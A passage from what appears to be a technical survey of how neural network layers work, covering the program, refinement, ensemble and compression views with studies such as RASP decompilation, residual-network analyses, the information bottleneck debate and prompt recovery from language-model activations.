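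Removing a layer hurt some tasks much more than others. On reversing, average accuracy fell from 99.9% to 23.1% with one layer instead of two. On strings with one kind of bracket, it fell only from 99.3% to 96.9%, although one layer cannot run the two-layer program. A one-layer model could sort almost as well as a two-layer one, apparently because there were only 100 possible symbols and it could count how often each appeared. So a network may learn a program with fewer steps than the one people find natural.

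Models can learn the written programs when training also rewards them for matching the programs' attention patterns. Weiss and colleagues tried this on three of the harder tasks, and the models learned similar patterns and got at least 99% of the answers right.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) narrowed RASP to describe what transformers can learn, not just what they can represent. It proposes that if a task has a short program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also succeed on longer ones. Such success doesn't prove that the transformer has learned the program, though that would be a natural explanation.

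Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, looked for programs inside models trained in the ordinary way. They first proved that a transformer similar to GPT-2 can be rewritten exactly as a program in a version of RASP, provided that its rescaling steps can be replaced by simpler linear ones. Almost any such transformer therefore "runs a program" in this sense, so we learn almost nothing about a model from being told that it does. The translation of a four-layer model that finds the most frequent symbol in a string has 16,201,616 lines.

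The claim that layers run a program is informative only if a much shorter program can reproduce the model's behavior. Huang and colleagues therefore removed parts of the program, checked whether the output changed, and replaced learned operations with simple standard ones where they could. They counted a program as faithful if it matched the model at every relevant position on at least 90% of inputs. A three-line program met this standard for the four-layer model.

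They applied the method to small models trained on strings of up to about 50 symbols and tested on strings of up to 150. The method found a faithful program for 17 of the 22 tasks on which a model succeeded on the longer strings, and for none of the six tasks on which models failed to generalize. When the method finds no program, the model may be using a patchwork of rules instead of a short program, but the method itself can also fail, for example when the simpler rescaling doesn't work.

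One of the recovered programs handles brackets nested up to four deep. The model's task was to list which symbols could come next. A single attention step computes the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the marker that starts each string. The MLP then allows a closing bracket if there have been more opening than closing ones, and allows the string to end if the two are equal. It allows another opening bracket if the surplus is less than four times the marker's share. The marker occurs only once, so its share equals that of a single bracket, and this comparison tests whether fewer than four brackets are open.

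This is much the same as the first step of the handwritten program, with the balance stored as a fraction. The model has no flag for earlier mistakes, but one isn't necessary if the string has been legal so far. Models for two other nesting limits used more complicated variants that gave opening and closing brackets different weights.

This is good evidence that training can produce short programs, but it comes only from models with up to four layers on artificial tasks. Huang and colleagues doubt that a whole language model would reduce to a simple program, given how varied its training text is, but they think it may contain short programs for particular tasks. Induction heads are a likely case, since the program Huang and colleagues recovered from a model that copies strings has the same two steps.

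## The view that layers refine one estimate step by step

On the refinement view, many layers repeat the same job and improve the result, whereas each layer in the bracket program does something different. In the textbook's example of a face with one eye in shadow, the first, third and fifth layers would all estimate where the eyes are. The estimate for the shadowed eye improves once the second layer has detected a face.

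### Features that keep their identity

In a residual network, the first block (a group of a few layers) in a stage makes a rough estimate of the stage's features, and the later blocks improve it. Greff and colleagues call this unrolled iterative estimation, because the network lays out the steps of a loop as a row of layers. Within a stage, each activation keeps its feature identity, meaning it represents the same feature after every block.

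Let $a_i^k$ be activation $i$ after block $k$, and let $A_i$ be the value it is converging to. Greff and colleagues express feature identity as a condition on the average error over all inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_i^k - A_i] = 0$$

An estimate can be far off for a particular photograph, but the errors must average to zero across photographs. Whatever a block adds must therefore also average to zero.

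To test this, they ran 5,000 photographs through ResNet-50. The average error was close to zero in the first three of its four stages, and the spread of the errors shrank from block to block. In the last stage, the blocks tended to underestimate the final values.

This is a fairly weak test. Suppose an activation is 1 for two photographs of dogs and −1 for two of cats, and that one animal of each kind is outdoors. If the next block changes the activation to 1 for outdoor photographs and −1 for indoor ones, the four changes are 0, −2, 2 and 0. They average zero, although the feature now means something else. The shrinking spread isn't decisive either, because nobody can observe $A_i$ directly. If the stage's final output is used in its place, even random steps would bring the activation closer to that output as fewer steps remained.

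Pictures of what a feature responds to are more direct evidence. Greff and colleagues reproduce some from a study that followed one feature through three blocks of ResNet-50. In the first block, the nine image patches that activated the feature most showed three light sources and six shiny highlights. In later blocks, eight of the top nine showed highlights. The feature still responded mainly to highlights, but had become more selective.

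The theory also explains why a block might change its input only slightly. For example, if the current estimate has an error variance of 1 and a new estimate with an independent error has a variance of 4, the best weighted average puts 0.8 on the current estimate and 0.2 on the new one. This lowers the variance to 0.8. Highway networks, close relatives of residual networks, learn weights of this kind.

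### Updates that reduce the loss

Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, gave refinement a more exact meaning. Let $F_l$ be what block $l$ adds to the activations $h_l$. Let $\mathcal{L}(h_l)$ be the loss, or measure of error, that the network would have if its final classifier read $h_l$ directly. To first order, the loss after the update is

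$$\mathcal{L}(h_l + F_l) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + F_l \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(h_l)$$

The gradient $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A small update therefore reduces the loss if its dot product with the gradient is negative, that is, if it points at least partly against the gradient.

Take a loss of $\tfrac{1}{2}(h_1 - 3)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_2 - 1)^2$, which is lowest at (3, 1). At $h = (1, 2)$ the loss is 2.5 and the gradient is (−2, 1). Here are three possible updates:

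| Update | Product with gradient | Predicted loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.1) | −0.5 | 2.0 | 2.025 |
| (0.1, 0.2) | 0 | 2.5 | 2.525 |
| (4, −2) | −10 | −7.5 | 2.5 |

The first update points directly against the gradient and lowers the loss. The second is perpendicular to the gradient, so it does not lower the loss. The third points in the right direction but is too large for the approximation to hold.

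Applying the formula to one block after another gives the loss at the end of the network:

$$\mathcal{L}(h_L) \approx \mathcal{L}(h_l) + \sum_{j=l}^{L-1} F_j \cdot \nabla \mathcal{L}(h_j)$$

Training reduces the left side, so it favors negative products on the right, but it doesn't require every product to be negative. A block could write a partial result that a later block uses but the classifier can't, and the earlier block's product might then be close to zero. Measurements are therefore needed to tell whether blocks refine the answer.

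Jastrzębski and colleagues measured the cosine between each block's update and the gradient in four residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The cosine is −1 when the update points directly opposite the gradient and 0 when the two are perpendicular. The average cosine was negative for every block and more negative in later blocks. Most later blocks also made small changes, so the first-order approximation is reasonable there.

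The first blocks behaved differently in two of the networks, which had few other layers that could build new features. Their updates were up to twice as long as their inputs, and removing the earliest blocks made performance collapse. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that residual networks build features mainly in early layers and refine them in later ones.

Even the later blocks may do more than refine the answer. In the last block of the 110-layer network, the cosine between the update and the loss gradient was only about −0.1. That is well beyond chance for a vector with 4,096 entries, but only about 1% of the update's squared length lies along the gradient, and the rest has no first-order effect on the loss.

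### Running the last block 20 more times

If the last block refines the answer, running it again might improve the answer further. Jastrzębski and colleagues applied the last block of the trained 110-layer network 20 extra times, but at first the activations exploded. If a block lengthens its input by 10%, applying it once does little harm, but applying it 20 times makes the activations almost seven times as long, and the block was not trained on such inputs. They therefore scaled down what the block added at each step, which kept the updates pointing against the gradient.

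The extra steps mostly helped borderline examples, meaning those where a change in probability of less than 10% would change whether the prediction was correct. The test set had 51 of these on average, and accuracy on them rose from 43% to 53%, or about five more photographs classified correctly. The loss on the training set fell from 0.0012 to 0.001, but the loss on the test set rose. So the block generalizes to more steps than it was trained for, but the benefit is tiny.

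The experiment bears on the objection that most networks do not strictly iterate, because iteration means applying the same function each time and their layers have different weights. Jastrzębski and colleagues themselves call using the same function a fundamental requirement of a truly iterative procedure.

One reply is that layers with different weights can still refine one estimate if they all estimate the same thing. For example, a numerical method that takes large steps first and small ones later applies a different function at each step but still improves a single estimate. Different weights may even help, because the errors that remain after ten steps probably differ in kind from those that remain after one.

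Another reply is that the functions may be similar enough to share weights. Greff and colleagues cite earlier work in which sharing weights within a stage sometimes did little harm. When Jastrzębski and colleagues made all blocks after the fourth in each stage share their weights, the network performed badly. Its performance recovered when they gave each use of the shared weights its own settings for a step that rescales the activations. The test error was then 6.6%. The original 110-layer network, which has three times as many weights, had an error of 6.1%, and a 38-layer network with about as many weights as the shared one had an error of 7.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the shared network did slightly worse than the 38-layer one.

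These results suggest that later blocks do related but not identical work. Looped models, which apply the same layers repeatedly, meet the strict definition.

### Residual networks as ensembles of short paths

A network can also tolerate the loss of a layer for a reason that has nothing to do with refinement. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, who ran the deletion and reordering experiments that Greff and colleagues set out to explain, wrote out the running sum in full. For two blocks $f_1$ and $f_2$ with input $y_0$, the output is

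$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2(y_0 + f_1(y_0))$$

With two blocks, information can reach the output by four paths, going through neither block, only the first, only the second, or both. Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so $n$ blocks have $2^n$. The 110-layer network has 54 blocks and about 18 quadrillion paths.

Deleting a block destroys half the paths. In VGG, which has no running sum, it breaks the only path. Veit and colleagues also deleted several blocks at once from the 110-layer network. The error rose smoothly and was still around 20% with ten blocks gone, although only about one path in a thousand remained. Removing twenty blocks caused a severe drop in performance. A smooth decline is typical of an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged.

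Over 95% of the paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. To find out which paths matter in training, Veit and colleagues measured how much of the gradient, the signal used to adjust the weights, reaches the input along paths of each length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of blocks on the path. Almost all of it came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

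Short paths also survive deletion better. Of the paths that pass through $x$ blocks, the share left after deleting $d$ of the $n$ blocks is

$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}$$

With ten of 54 blocks gone, this is about 10% for paths through ten blocks, but only 0.04% for paths through 27.

Veit and colleagues then trained a new network using a random 23 of the 54 blocks at each step, so that training mostly used short paths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the full network, which is not a significant difference. *Multi-Residual Networks* (2016) replaced depth with width. A 14-layer network with ten parallel functions in each block had an error of 6.4%, about the same as 110-layer networks with as many weights. An eight-layer version did worse, at 7.4%, so the order of some steps probably still matters. *On residual network depth* (2025) derived an exact formula for the implicit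 ensemble, in which adding blocks is like adding members.

### Averaging errors or correcting them

An ensemble and a refinement process can both get more accurate with depth, but in different ways. Suppose the right answer is 10. Three members of an ensemble might output 7, 12 and 11, and their errors cancel in the average. A refinement process might start at 2 and halve the error at each step, giving 6, 8 and 9. Each refinement step depends on the current estimate, whereas the ensemble members' outputs don't depend on each other.

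Refinement and ensembling respond differently when an experimenter disturbs the estimate. Subtracting 4 after the first refinement step turns the 6 into a 2, and the next two steps bring it to 6 and then 8. The final error is only 1 larger than it would have been without the subtraction. In a residual network that works as an ensemble, each member adds its share of the average to the running sum. Subtracting 4 from that sum would shift the final answer by 4, because no later member would correct it.

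Greff and colleagues also doubted the ensemble account because it doesn't explain how each layer can work with many different inputs, as it must if the network consists of many smaller ones. On the refinement view, these inputs all describe the same features, with varying accuracy.

The two accounts also predict different gains from depth. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, built attention models in which every layer makes its own prediction from the same fixed context and the output is the average. The error of such a model with $L$ layers is exactly

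$$R_L = C_L + \frac{A_L - C_L}{L}$$

$A_L$ is the average squared error of a single layer's prediction, and $C_L$ is the part of the error that the layers share. If these are 5 and 1, one layer has an error of 5, four layers have 2, and sixteen have 1.25. Averaging can't bring the error below 1, because it can't remove a mistake that every layer makes. On a task of averaging the labels of the two most relevant examples, the trained models' error in excess of the shared part fell roughly in proportion to $1/L$. These models are built as ensembles, so the result shows how an ensemble's error changes with depth but is not evidence that ordinary language models are ensembles.

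Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, looked for this pattern in real language models. They fitted a formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla family, which covers many widths and depths. The part of the loss that depends on the number of layers $\ell$ fell as $\ell^{-1.2 \pm 0.3}$, which is consistent with the $\ell^{-1}$ expected from averaging. In small artificial networks that learned to imitate a smooth step-by-step process, the scaling steepened to $\ell^{-3}$ once training had converged.

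Liu and colleagues also compared the directions in which neighboring layers move the activations of Pythia, a family of open language models. The directions were only weakly related, whereas on a smooth path they would be similar. The researchers conclude that most layers probably act as an ensemble, though they can't rule out other mechanisms. They add that layers may form groups with different functions and average errors within each group.

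This is decent evidence against smooth refinement but weaker evidence against refinement in general. Steepest descent, a standard way of improving an estimate, takes each step perpendicular to the last when every step has the best possible length. A better test would be to disturb the estimate in one layer and see whether later layers correct it.

### Reading the answer early

If neighboring layers store the same content with increasing accuracy, removing one should do little harm, and the answer should be readable before the last layer. Researchers test the first prediction by skipping layers and the second by applying a lens to intermediate layers.

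*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four language models. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time, compared with 33% in the final layer. The model later replaced about 80% of these early guesses. In their account, which Gupta and colleagues call "Guess-then-Refine", the model starts with common words because they are the best guesses when it has barely taken the context into account. They checked that the bias toward common words did not come from the lens.

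The final answer appears earlier for some words than for others. In both Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20. For facts with three-token answers, such as "New York City", Pythia-6.9B needed about 27 layers for the first token, 20 for the second and 12 for the third. The later tokens are easier to predict because the first token determines which answer the model gives.

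A change in the top token can still fit the refinement view, because the full set of probabilities may improve gradually. Results on multiple-choice questions fit it less well. The models first moved the valid options, such as A, B, C and D, to the top of the ranking, usually within the first half of the layers, and chose between them later. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this by patching activations from a question about sentiment into a multiple-choice question. Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter after a patch in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a patch in a late layer. Finding the options and choosing one are different steps, as expected under the program view, although each step may involve refinement.

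The type of work may change with depth too. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, a study of Pythia-410M, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) switched off attention at the earlier positions from a chosen layer onward. Predictions generally changed less when they started at a later layer. Switching off the MLPs at all positions disrupted the model's top choice far more than switching off attention did. The researchers suggest that attention first gathers context and the MLPs then refine the result at each position, but they tested only one model on a few prompts.

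Early exit applies the same idea by stopping the forward pass at a middle layer once the prediction is good enough. Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, estimated how much computation this could save. They gave the exit rule an advantage by letting it compare each layer's token scores with the final ones, which a real system can't know in advance. They then chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about five points.

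| Model | Layers skipped, general knowledge (MMLU) | Layers skipped, school math (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 4.69% | 2.13% |
| Llama3-8B | 0.18% | 0.04% |
| Llama4-Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10% | 0.62% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% |

Most of the newer models allowed almost no skipping, and even the best case saved only about 7%. Wei and colleagues see the room for skipping decline across model generations, though GPT-OSS-20B is a clear exception. Larger models generally had more potential for early exit than smaller ones. In Pythia-12B, the middle layers became less similar to the final layer as training went on, so training seems to have made them less like drafts of the final output.

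The results count against a simple version of the refinement view, in which every layer contains a readable draft of the answer. But Wei and colleagues read the middle layers with the model's own output step, as the plain logit lens does, so they may have missed answers that those layers encode differently. They note that early exit can work better with extra training or added output steps.

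## The view that layers discard what the task does not need

A photograph of a dog also records the grass, the weather and the shadows. A network that only has to name the animal could discard these details. The compression view holds that layers discard such details progressively, and that this helps explain why trained networks work on new inputs. If so, a middle layer should contain less information about the input than the layers before it, but still nearly everything the task requires.

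### Mutual information

Testing this requires a way to measure how much a layer contains. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely inputs have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one of them. The mutual information between the input $X$ and a layer's activations $T$ is the amount by which knowing $T$ reduces the uncertainty about $X$:

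$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T)$$

Suppose the distance network receives one of four pairs with equal probability: (3, 5), (5, 3), (3, 10) or (10, 3). The first layer produces (0, 2), (2, 0), (0, 7) or (7, 0), respectively. Each pair gives a different result, so the mutual information between the input and the first layer is 2 bits. The outputs are 2, 2, 7 and 7. They are the same for either order of the inputs, so the mutual information between the input and the output is 1 bit. The second layer has discarded the order, which the task does not need.

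No later layer could bring the order back. According to the data processing inequality, if each layer computes its activations only from those of the layer before, information about the input can only stay the same or fall:

$$I(X;T_1) \ge I(X;T_2) \ge I(X;T_3) \ge \dots$$

For a transformer, this applies to the residual stream at all positions taken together. The vector at a single position can gain information about the prompt, because attention copies that information from other positions.

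### The information bottleneck

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, built a theory of deep learning on these quantities. If $Y$ is the label that the network should predict, a good representation keeps information about $Y$ and as little else as possible. It minimizes

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $\beta$ sets the value of a bit about the label. In the example, $Y$ is the distance. The first layer scores $2 - \beta$ and the output scores $1 - \beta$, so the output is the better representation for any $\beta$. A layer that produced the same number for every input would score 0, which beats both if $\beta$ is below 1.

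The data processing inequality also applies to information about the label, so later layers cannot recover relevant information that an earlier layer discards. Each layer therefore has to compress its input while keeping what is relevant to the label. Tishby and Zaslavsky compare the progression from low-level to high-level features to gradually lowering $\beta$.

Tishby and Zaslavsky argue that compression helps with new inputs because a network learns from a limited number of examples, $n$. The error in estimating $I(T;Y)$ from those examples is at most proportional to $K/\sqrt{n}$, where $K$ is effectively $2^{I(X;T)}$. One more bit of information about the input doubles $K$, so keeping the same bound requires four times as many examples. Raw pixels contain at least as much information about the label as any layer, but they are far too complex for the bound to be useful. They conclude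 that compression is necessary for generalization. The bound describes the worst case, though, so a network that keeps more information could still do well.

Two years later, *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby, 2017) reported observing this compression. The network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units and sorted 4,096 possible inputs into two classes. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby estimated the mutual information by dividing the range of each activation into 30 bins and treating all values in a bin as equal.

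In a short first phase of training, the layers gained information about both the input and the label. In a much longer second phase, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of ordinary training, which adjusts the weights using a few examples at a time. They also argued that the layers ended up very close to the theoretical optimum. If they were right, a single trade-off would explain what the layers do, what most of training is for and why networks generalize.

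### Four inputs and thirty bins

The bins, which aren't part of the network, can produce both phases on their own. For example, one unit might compute $\tanh(wx)$, where tanh is an S-shaped function that flattens near −1 and 1. The input $x$ is 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and the weight $w$ grows during training. With 30 bins between −1 and 1, each bin is about 0.067 wide.

| Weight | Activations for inputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Exact information | Information from bins |
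|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010, 0.020, 0.030, 0.040 | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.100, 0.197, 0.291, 0.380 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 1 | 0.762, 0.964, 0.995, 0.999 | 2 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 2 | 0.964, 0.9993, 0.99999, 0.9999998 | 2 bits | 0 bits |

The four activations differ in every row, so the exact information is always 2 bits. The binned estimate rises and then falls because the activations first spread out and then crowd into the top bin.

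Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) reproduced the two phases with the original code in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*. They then replaced tanh with ReLU, the function in the distance network that turns negative values into zero. The compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. To explain the difference, they analyzed a single unit like the one above, but with continuous inputs. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights spread the positive activations over more bins.

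They also found that compression and generalization don't always occur together. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data compressed substantially but overfitted, while linear networks generalized well without compressing. Randomness in the updates didn't cause the compression, because tanh networks still compressed when every update used the whole training set.

Even two networks that compute the same function can give different readings. Multiplying the first-layer weights of the distance network by 10 and dividing the second-layer weights by 10 leaves every output unchanged but moves the middle activations ten times further apart, which can put them in different bins.

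One experiment by Saxe and colleagues supports a narrower version of the compression view. They trained a linear network on 100 inputs, only 30 of which mattered for the task. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose and then fell, while information about the 30 relevant ones increased. Total information did not fall, and there was no separate compression phase.

Saxe and colleagues' measurement also relies on treating the activations as if they contained random noise. If a single activation receives one distracting input with weight $w$, and the input and noise both have variance 1, the information is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1 + w^2)$. Lowering $w$ from 1 to 0.1 reduces it from 0.5 bits to about 0.007. Without the noise, the activation would determine the input exactly for any nonzero $w$.

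### Compression as clustering

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) showed that in a network without noise whose activation function always increases, as tanh does, the exact mutual information between the input and a layer is infinite if the inputs are continuous. If there are finitely many inputs, it equals their entropy for almost all weights. In the network with 4,096 inputs, every tanh layer, even one with only a few units, therefore contains 12 bits throughout training, because arbitrarily small differences between activations can carry information. The estimates approach this value as the bins shrink, so the fall that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported must come from how they estimated the information.

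To make the mutual information meaningful, Goldfeld and colleagues added a little random noise to the middle activations during both training and use. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 barely changed the number of errors (51 instead of 50), while 0.5 raised it to about 2,200. Noise blurs activations that lie close together, so the mutual information reflects roughly how many groups of inputs a layer keeps clearly apart.

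In these noisy networks, the information fell during training only in some cases, but it always tracked how tightly the activations clustered. Activations for inputs of the same class moved closer together, and the clusters were tighter in deeper layers. Ordinary networks formed clusters too, and the binned estimates turned out to measure this clustering.

The original experiments had thus detected a real effect, in which layers shrink the differences between inputs that share a label. This isn't a loss of information, because a difference can become very small without vanishing.

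Image classifiers can also preserve all the information in their input until the final stage. A layer can be made reversible by splitting its input into two halves, $a$ and $b$, and outputting $(b,\ a + F(b))$. Subtracting $F(b)$ recovers $a$, whatever $F$ is. *i-RevNet* (2018) used such layers in an image classifier whose last convolutional layer still determines the input exactly. On ImageNet, the network was as accurate as residual networks with a similar number of layers, and its activations also contracted and separated with depth.

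### Why language models keep the whole prompt

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* that transformers almost never turn two different prompts into the same internal representation. One might have expected otherwise, since nobody designed transformers to be reversible, attention averages vectors, and the rescaling steps can turn different vectors into the same one. A function is injective if it never gives two inputs the same output.

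Suppose a model with two weights has the final activation $w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$. The inputs (3, 5) and (5, 3) produce the same activation only if $3w_1 + 5w_2 = 5w_1 + 3w_2$, which means $w_1 = w_2$. On a plot of all possible weight pairs, the pairs with $w_1 = w_2$ form a line. A line has no area, so the probability that randomly chosen weights fall on it is zero.

The proof for a transformer treats the squared distance between the final vectors at two prompts' last positions as a function of the weights. It has three steps.

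1. The components of the transformer are analytic, a strong form of smoothness. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set without volume, like the line above.
2. The distance isn't zero everywhere. If the prompts first differ at position 4, for example, one can choose weights that make an attention head copy that token to the last position, which separates the two vectors.
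3. Random initial weights therefore avoid collisions with probability one. A step of gradient descent can stretch and bend regions of the space of weights, but it can't squeeze a region with volume into a set without any, so training doesn't create collisions.

There are only finitely many prompts up to a given length, so the result holds for all pairs at once. It also extends to the middle layers, because the final vector depends on the prompt only through the activations of each earlier layer. Those activations, taken over all positions, must therefore also identify the prompt.

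The theorem requires random initial weights from a continuous distribution and analytic activation functions such as GELU or tanh, which rules out ReLU. The proof covers a finite number of gradient descent steps with step sizes between 0 and 1. Someone could still engineer a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector.

The theorem also treats activations as real numbers with unlimited precision, but computers store them with finite precision, which matters for long prompts. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has at most $2^{65{,}536}$ possible values. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 takes about 17 bits to specify, so there are more possible 4,000-token prompts than possible vectors. Some of these prompts must therefore share a final vector, although a search might never find such a pair.

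Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions in six language models. They compared the last-position vectors of 100,000 prompts, about five billion pairs, and found none closer than their threshold of $10^{-6}$. The closest pair in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 apart in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the end. They then took the ten prompts with the closest vectors and extended each with every token in the vocabulary. This gave more than 343 billion pairs for each of two models, and none collided. Rounding the weights to 4 bits didn't produce collisions either.

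### Reading the prompt back from the activations

Nikolaou and colleagues also built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt from the activations of one layer. The vector at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so SIPIT can recover the prompt one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". SIPIT runs the model on each of the three tokens and finds that only "a" reproduces the first vector. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" reproduces the second.

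Trying every token would be slow with a real vocabulary, so SIPIT uses gradients to choose which to try first. It recovered all 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds each, compared with more than an hour when it tried tokens in random order. On a 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, it tested only about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token and again made no errors. SIPIT needs the model's weights and the vectors at all positions. The last vector alone is enough in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work.

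A different search method can fail on the same activations. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) also used GPT-2 Small, but its method adjusts a continuous vector until it reproduces the target and then looks for a matching token nearby. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly, and 97.5% with twice as many steps and 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000. Most failures involved common function words, whose starting vectors have many close neighbors. In a direct comparison on 100 prompts, SIPIT recovered all of them, so the errors came from the search and not from missing information.

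These results rule out a literal reading of the compression view for language models, at least for prompts of ordinary length. They don't show that the model uses everything it keeps. SIPIT finds a token by rerunning the model on one guess after another, which no later layer can do. Two vectors may also be so close that later layers produce nearly the same output for both. And the theorem holds for random weights before training, so injectivity is not evidence of what the layers learn in training.

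### Usable information

Mutual information ignores how hard it is to extract what a layer contains. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates this with encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with an opponent's plans even if nobody can decrypt them. It proposes a measure that depends on the reader. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of predictors available, such as all linear probes. The usable information is the amount by which the activations reduce the best prediction loss that these predictors can reach:

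$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(T \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest average loss that predictors in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve without the activations, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid T)$ is the lowest they can achieve with them. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible predictor, their difference is ordinary mutual information.

Usable information can rise from one layer to the next. Suppose the inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is whether they are equal. A linear probe on $a$ and $b$ can't do better than guessing, so the usable information about the label is 0 bits. Now add a layer that computes

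$$h = (\max(0,\ a + b),\ \max(0,\ -a - b))$$

The sum $h_1 + h_2$ is 2 if the inputs are equal and 0 if they aren't, so a linear probe can read the label perfectly. The usable information about the label has risen from 0 bits to 1. The total information about the input has fallen from 2 bits to 1.5, because (1, −1) and (−1, 1) now both give (0, 0).

*Data Checklist* (2024) points out that this doesn't violate the data processing inequality, because the layer makes existing information easier to use without adding any. The same reasoning explains the falling probe errors in ResNet-50. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) adds that a representation that encodes the label in a highly nonlinear way may have high total information but little that is usable.

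A compression view that fits language models would therefore be about usable information. In this view, layers make irrelevant details harder for later layers to extract, even if SIPIT can still recover them.

### Feeding stored activations to later layers

A layer's output matters most as input to the next layer. *CoMem* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well later layers can use activations that earlier layers computed in a separate run. Its system saves time when people ask many questions about the same documents. It cuts a document into 512-token chunks, runs each chunk separately through the first layers of the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, and stores the residual stream. When a question arrives, the system runs it separately through the same first layers, then combines it with up to 12 selected chunks and runs the remaining layers on all of them together.

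The remaining layers had not originally been trained on such inputs, so Liu, Qi and colleagues trained an adapter, a small set of additional weights, for them. They tested the system on RULER, a set of artificial tasks such as finding facts in long texts. For comparison, they also ran the same selected text and the question together through all 36 layers.

| Layers run in advance | Score with stored activations | Score with all layers run together | Speed of reading the selected text |
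|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 98.29 | 99.20 | 1.17 times as fast |
| 9 | 97.55 | 99.20 | 1.27 times as fast |
| 12 | 96.07 | 99.19 | 1.40 times as fast |
| 18 | 55.41 | 99.20 | 1.81 times as fast |

The collapse at layer 18 may occur because the 18 remaining layers are too few to do the whole search. In an ordinary run, the question can draw on the text from the first layer onward, and each chunk can draw on earlier ones. With stored activations, both have to wait until layer 18. The collapse therefore doesn't show that the first 18 layers discard the details of the text. When all layers run together, the later layers also work from the activations at layer 18, and the score is 99.20.

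Missing context also explains most of the smaller loss at layer 12. On a test with several similar facts, stored activations scored 92.5. Letting the first 12 layers see the whole document raised the score to 100, and letting them see only the 32 tokens before each chunk raised it to 98.5.

The comparison between depths is further confounded because each depth has its own adapter. The layer 18 adapter covers fewer layers than the layer 6 adapter and has 44 million weights instead of 73 million. The scores also depend on the task. At layer 12, accuracy on LongEval, another test of retrieval from long texts, fell from 97.2 to 69.0.

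The adapter gives the clearest demonstration of usable information. When tested on finding one fact in 8,000 tokens, the system using layer 12 activations scored 36% without the adapter and 100% with it. The stored activations were the same both times, and only the layers that read them had changed.

### The compression valley

Language models do show a kind of compression in their middle layers. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely the token vectors of a prompt spread over different directions. They multiply the matrix of token vectors $Z$ by its transpose and divide each eigenvalue of $ZZ^\top$ by the sum of all of them. The resulting shares $p_i$ add up to 1, and their entropy is

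$$S = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Two token vectors of equal length at right angles have shares of 0.5 and 0.5, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If their cosine is 0.99, the shares are 0.995 and 0.005, and the entropy is about 0.05 bits. The two vectors still differ, so low entropy doesn't mean the model has lost information about the tokens.

In models that predict the next token, such as Pythia, this entropy drops markedly in the middle layers, which Skean and colleagues call a "compression valley". Entropy changes much less in BERT, which fills in missing words using the words on both sides. Image transformers that predict an image piece by piece have a similar valley, so Skean and colleagues think the training objective matters more than the type of data.

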